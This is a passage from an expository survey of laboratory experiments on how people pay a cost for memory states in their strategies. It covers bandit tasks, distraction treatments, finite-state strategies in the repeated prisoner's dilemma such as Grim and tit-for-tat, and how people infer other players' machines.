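| Pattern of play | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 35% | 72% |
| Staying with the first arm | 18% | 12% |
| Little or no use of past payoffs | 42% | 3% |

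Misunderstanding the instructions explains only part of this. Among subjects who made at most one mistake in a quiz about the game, 50% of those without help and 85% of those with help used the best plan. By the end of the session, nearly 90% of those in this group who had help were playing optimally.

The strongest evidence comes from subjects who used the best plan. Among those with good quiz scores, 75% of subjects without help always started with the same arm, which reduces the plan to three states, while 79% of those with help varied the first arm and so used four. Always starting with the same arm earns no extra points, so it is hard to explain except as a way to keep track of less. The design exaggerated the contrast a little, because picking the same arm required checking which of two letters came first in the alphabet. This gave people who didn't mind tracking states a small reason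 to pick at random.

### What the distraction treatment rules out

Playing without help is harder, so people might simply have made more mistakes. Banovetz and Oprea tested this with another 60 people, who played without help and also had to remember a letter that flashed up after each round. They earned 300 points for typing five of these letters correctly.

The extra task nearly doubled the time people took over each choice, but it did not push them towards simpler rules:

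| States in the subject's rule | Without help | Without help, with distraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 48% |
| 2 | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 27% | 26% |
| 4 | 14% | 13% |

These figures leave out subjects whose play fitted none of the rules. Their share rose from 13% to 23%. So making the task generally harder made play more erratic, while removing the need to track the past changed which rules people chose.

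The result also counts slightly against the idea that states are a burden on memory. If tracking a state took up the same memory as holding five letters, the letters should have made states more costly. Oprea's finding that people do not mind having to remember past events is further evidence against the idea. The screen may have helped because it displayed each arm's payoff, which made the current state obvious. A subject looking at a full list of past events would still have to work out which state they were in.

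The display might also have taught people the best plan by reminding them that one arm was still untried. In January 2022, Banovetz and Oprea therefore had 61 people play ten games with the display and then ten without it. After losing the display, 38% of them switched to a rule with fewer states, compared with 7% of the people who had it throughout. Since they had already had ten games to learn from the display, this is good evidence that tracking states affects which rule people choose.

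Banovetz and Oprea conclude that people dislike complex rules and deliberately avoid them. But people may also choose a simple rule because they expect to make mistakes with a complex one. Banovetz and Oprea cite Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, who found that people with lower IQ scores chose simpler strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and attributed this to the risk of error. The two explanations can lead to much the same predictions, but if mistakes barely reduce payoffs, only dislike would still lead people to simplify.

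### Cooperation that takes more states

The bandit task has no opponent, but Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, studied people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round. He made the action that counts as cooperating, or the one that counts as defecting, depend on the state of the game, which changed how many states a rule needed in order to cooperate.

Suppose, for example, that button A cooperates in some rounds and button B in others, while button C always defects. A player can still defect forever with one state, but cooperating in every round now requires at least two, because the player has to switch between A and B.

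When Jones made cooperative strategies more complex, subjects became less likely to use them and more likely to use a simpler, selfish one. We would expect this if people found states costly. Banovetz and Oprea regard it as indirect evidence, though, because Jones's change also turned the dilemma into a different kind of game. People may have cooperated less because they found the new game confusing or expected their opponents to.

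### Which machines people use

Researchers have two main ways of finding out which machines people use in an ordinary repeated dilemma. One is to infer them from play. The researcher lists some candidate machines and assumes that each player follows one of them but occasionally makes mistakes. The researcher then estimates what share of players uses each machine by finding the shares that make the observed choices most likely. In 2006, Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim used a similar approach to infer strategies from actions in trust games.

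Inference from play is especially weak at identifying threats, because grim, tit-for-tat and always cooperating look the same until somebody defects. The results also depend on the list of candidate machines, since a machine missing from it cannot receive a share.

The other way is to ask players for the whole rule, including the parts they may never use. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects specify their strategies. The most common were always defecting, tit-for-tat and Grim. Win-stay, lose-shift was rare, although in theory it recovers well from errors.

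According to Oprea, a 2018 review by Dal Bó and Fréchette finds that these three strategies also dominate the wider literature, accounting for more than 70% of strategies in most studies and treatments. Adding always cooperating and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting brings the total above 75% in most studies. None of the five has more than two states.

Others, including Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha in 2018, let subjects build their own strategies. The same three rules are common in these experiments, but some subjects also use rules that depend on rounds before the previous one. Such rules help explain why cooperation declines during a match, and the usual method of inferring strategies from play can miss them.

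Oprea argues that his prices help explain the popularity of simple rules. He estimates that Grim is the cheapest rule that responds to the opponent. It costs about a third as much as the most complex of the 18 strategies he priced, which defects in round 1 and then punishes only after three defections. He also notes that people are more likely to give up always defecting when cooperation pays more or the game is likely to last longer. That pattern is weak evidence for a cost of states, because standard theory also predicts it.

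Experiments with noise provide better evidence that people find extra states costly. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) compared ordinary games with games that had the same payoffs but in which the computer sometimes changed a player's action. According to Oprea, most subjects in the noisy games used strategies more complex than tit-for-tat, such as waiting for two or three defections before punishing, while few did so in the ordinary games. A simple rule can lead to long rounds of retaliation after an accidental defection, so extra states earn more when there is noise. People seem willing to use extra states when doing so raises their earnings, and to avoid them otherwise.

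### Do people drop unused threats?

The costly-state model is best known for predicting that players drop threats they never have to carry out. The evidence appears to contradict this. Tit-for-tat and Grim are two of the three most common strategies. Always cooperating needs only one state and would do just as well against either of them, but it is not among the top three.

The patterns of cooperation also differ from those in Rubinstein and Abreu's equilibria. Tit-for-tat and Grim players cooperate from the first round, without an opening display or turn-taking.

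But people in an experiment, unlike players in the theory, do not know which machine they are facing. Always defecting is also one of the three most common strategies, so players often have to carry out their threat to punish. Suppose a share p of opponents always defect and the rest play Grim or tit-for-tat. With δ = 0.9, a Grim player facing a defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 0.9 per round. A player who always cooperates gets 0 against a defector. Both get 3 per round against everyone else, so the punishing state is worth 0.9p per round. If only one opponent in ten always defects, it is worth 0.09, and a player would keep it unless a state cost more than that.

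In a mixed population, the punishment states of Grim and tit-for-tat are seldom completely idle, so the popularity of these rules does not rule out a preference for fewer states. The theoretical result that players drop idle states requires each player to be certain of the opponent's machine and to act on even the slightest preference for a simpler machine. Laboratory subjects who play a series of strangers are far from meeting either condition. A fair test would need pairs of players who knew each other's rules well, and a way to see whether their rules still included a punishment.

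Robot opponents give an experimenter more control because a robot's machine is fixed. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated dilemma against robots, and their strategic errors were related to differences in cognitive ability. This suggests that behaviour departs from theory partly because good replies are hard to find, a difficulty the machine game leaves out.

### Working out someone else's machine

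People may also struggle to work out which machine an opponent is using. *On the complexity of forming mental models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024) tested how well people can infer a machine from what it does. In the main treatment, 99 people each saw data from eight machines with two or three states. For each machine, they saw 12 inputs with the resulting outputs, then predicted the outputs for 12 more inputs, earning $0.35 per correct answer. Each time, only one machine with fewer than four states fitted the data they saw.

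People succeeded, meaning that they got at least 11 of the 12 predictions right, only 41% of the time. All four of the two-state machines have the same structure as machines described earlier:

| Two-state machine | Transitions | Share of people who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate, whatever the input | 2 | 76% |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 64% |
| Taking turns | 3 | 35% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 22% |

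The number of states predicted difficulty poorly. People succeeded 49% of the time with two-state machines and 32% with three-state ones, but among machines with the same number of states, the gap in success rates between the easiest and the hardest averaged about 60 percentage points. A three-state machine that repeats a fixed pattern had a success rate of 73%, far higher than that of the two-state machine win-stay, lose-shift.

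The best predictors were two measures of how much information a person must process to use the machine. One counts the cases the person must distinguish. Predicting tit-for-tat requires only the last input, which gives two cases, while predicting win-stay, lose-shift requires the last input and the last output, which gives four. The alternator has two cases and taking turns has three. Among two-state machines, the success rate falls as the number of cases rises. The other measure, which counts how many past inputs and outputs a person must attend to, did about equally well.

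This may be one reason tit-for-tat is much more common in experiments than win-stay, lose-shift. The two have the same number of states and transitions, but an opponent is about three times as likely to work out tit-for-tat. However, Kendall and Oprea's subjects only watched, whereas a player in a real match can also test an opponent by defecting, at the risk of setting off a punishment. Kendall and Oprea also left out machines with an absorbing state, such as Grim.

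Many people could also use a machine without being able to describe it. When asked to explain the rule to someone else, subjects described it correctly only about 65% as often as they predicted correctly. Experiments that ask people to write down their strategies may therefore miss some of what they do.

In a second treatment, 101 people saw data that several machines could have produced. Those who settled on one of these machines chose the simplest, by the same two measures, more than two-thirds of the time. They would have done so less than a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Eliaz assumes a similar preference for simplicity in players' forecasts of each other.

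In an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* (2013), people built finite-state models to fit records of past games. They successfully identified unconditional strategies, strategies that punish and strategies that count. Models that did not fit tended to be more complex than necessary. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes. If players make the same inference about their opponents, a player who drops an unused threat may still be safe from defection for some time, because the opponent still assumes the threat is there.
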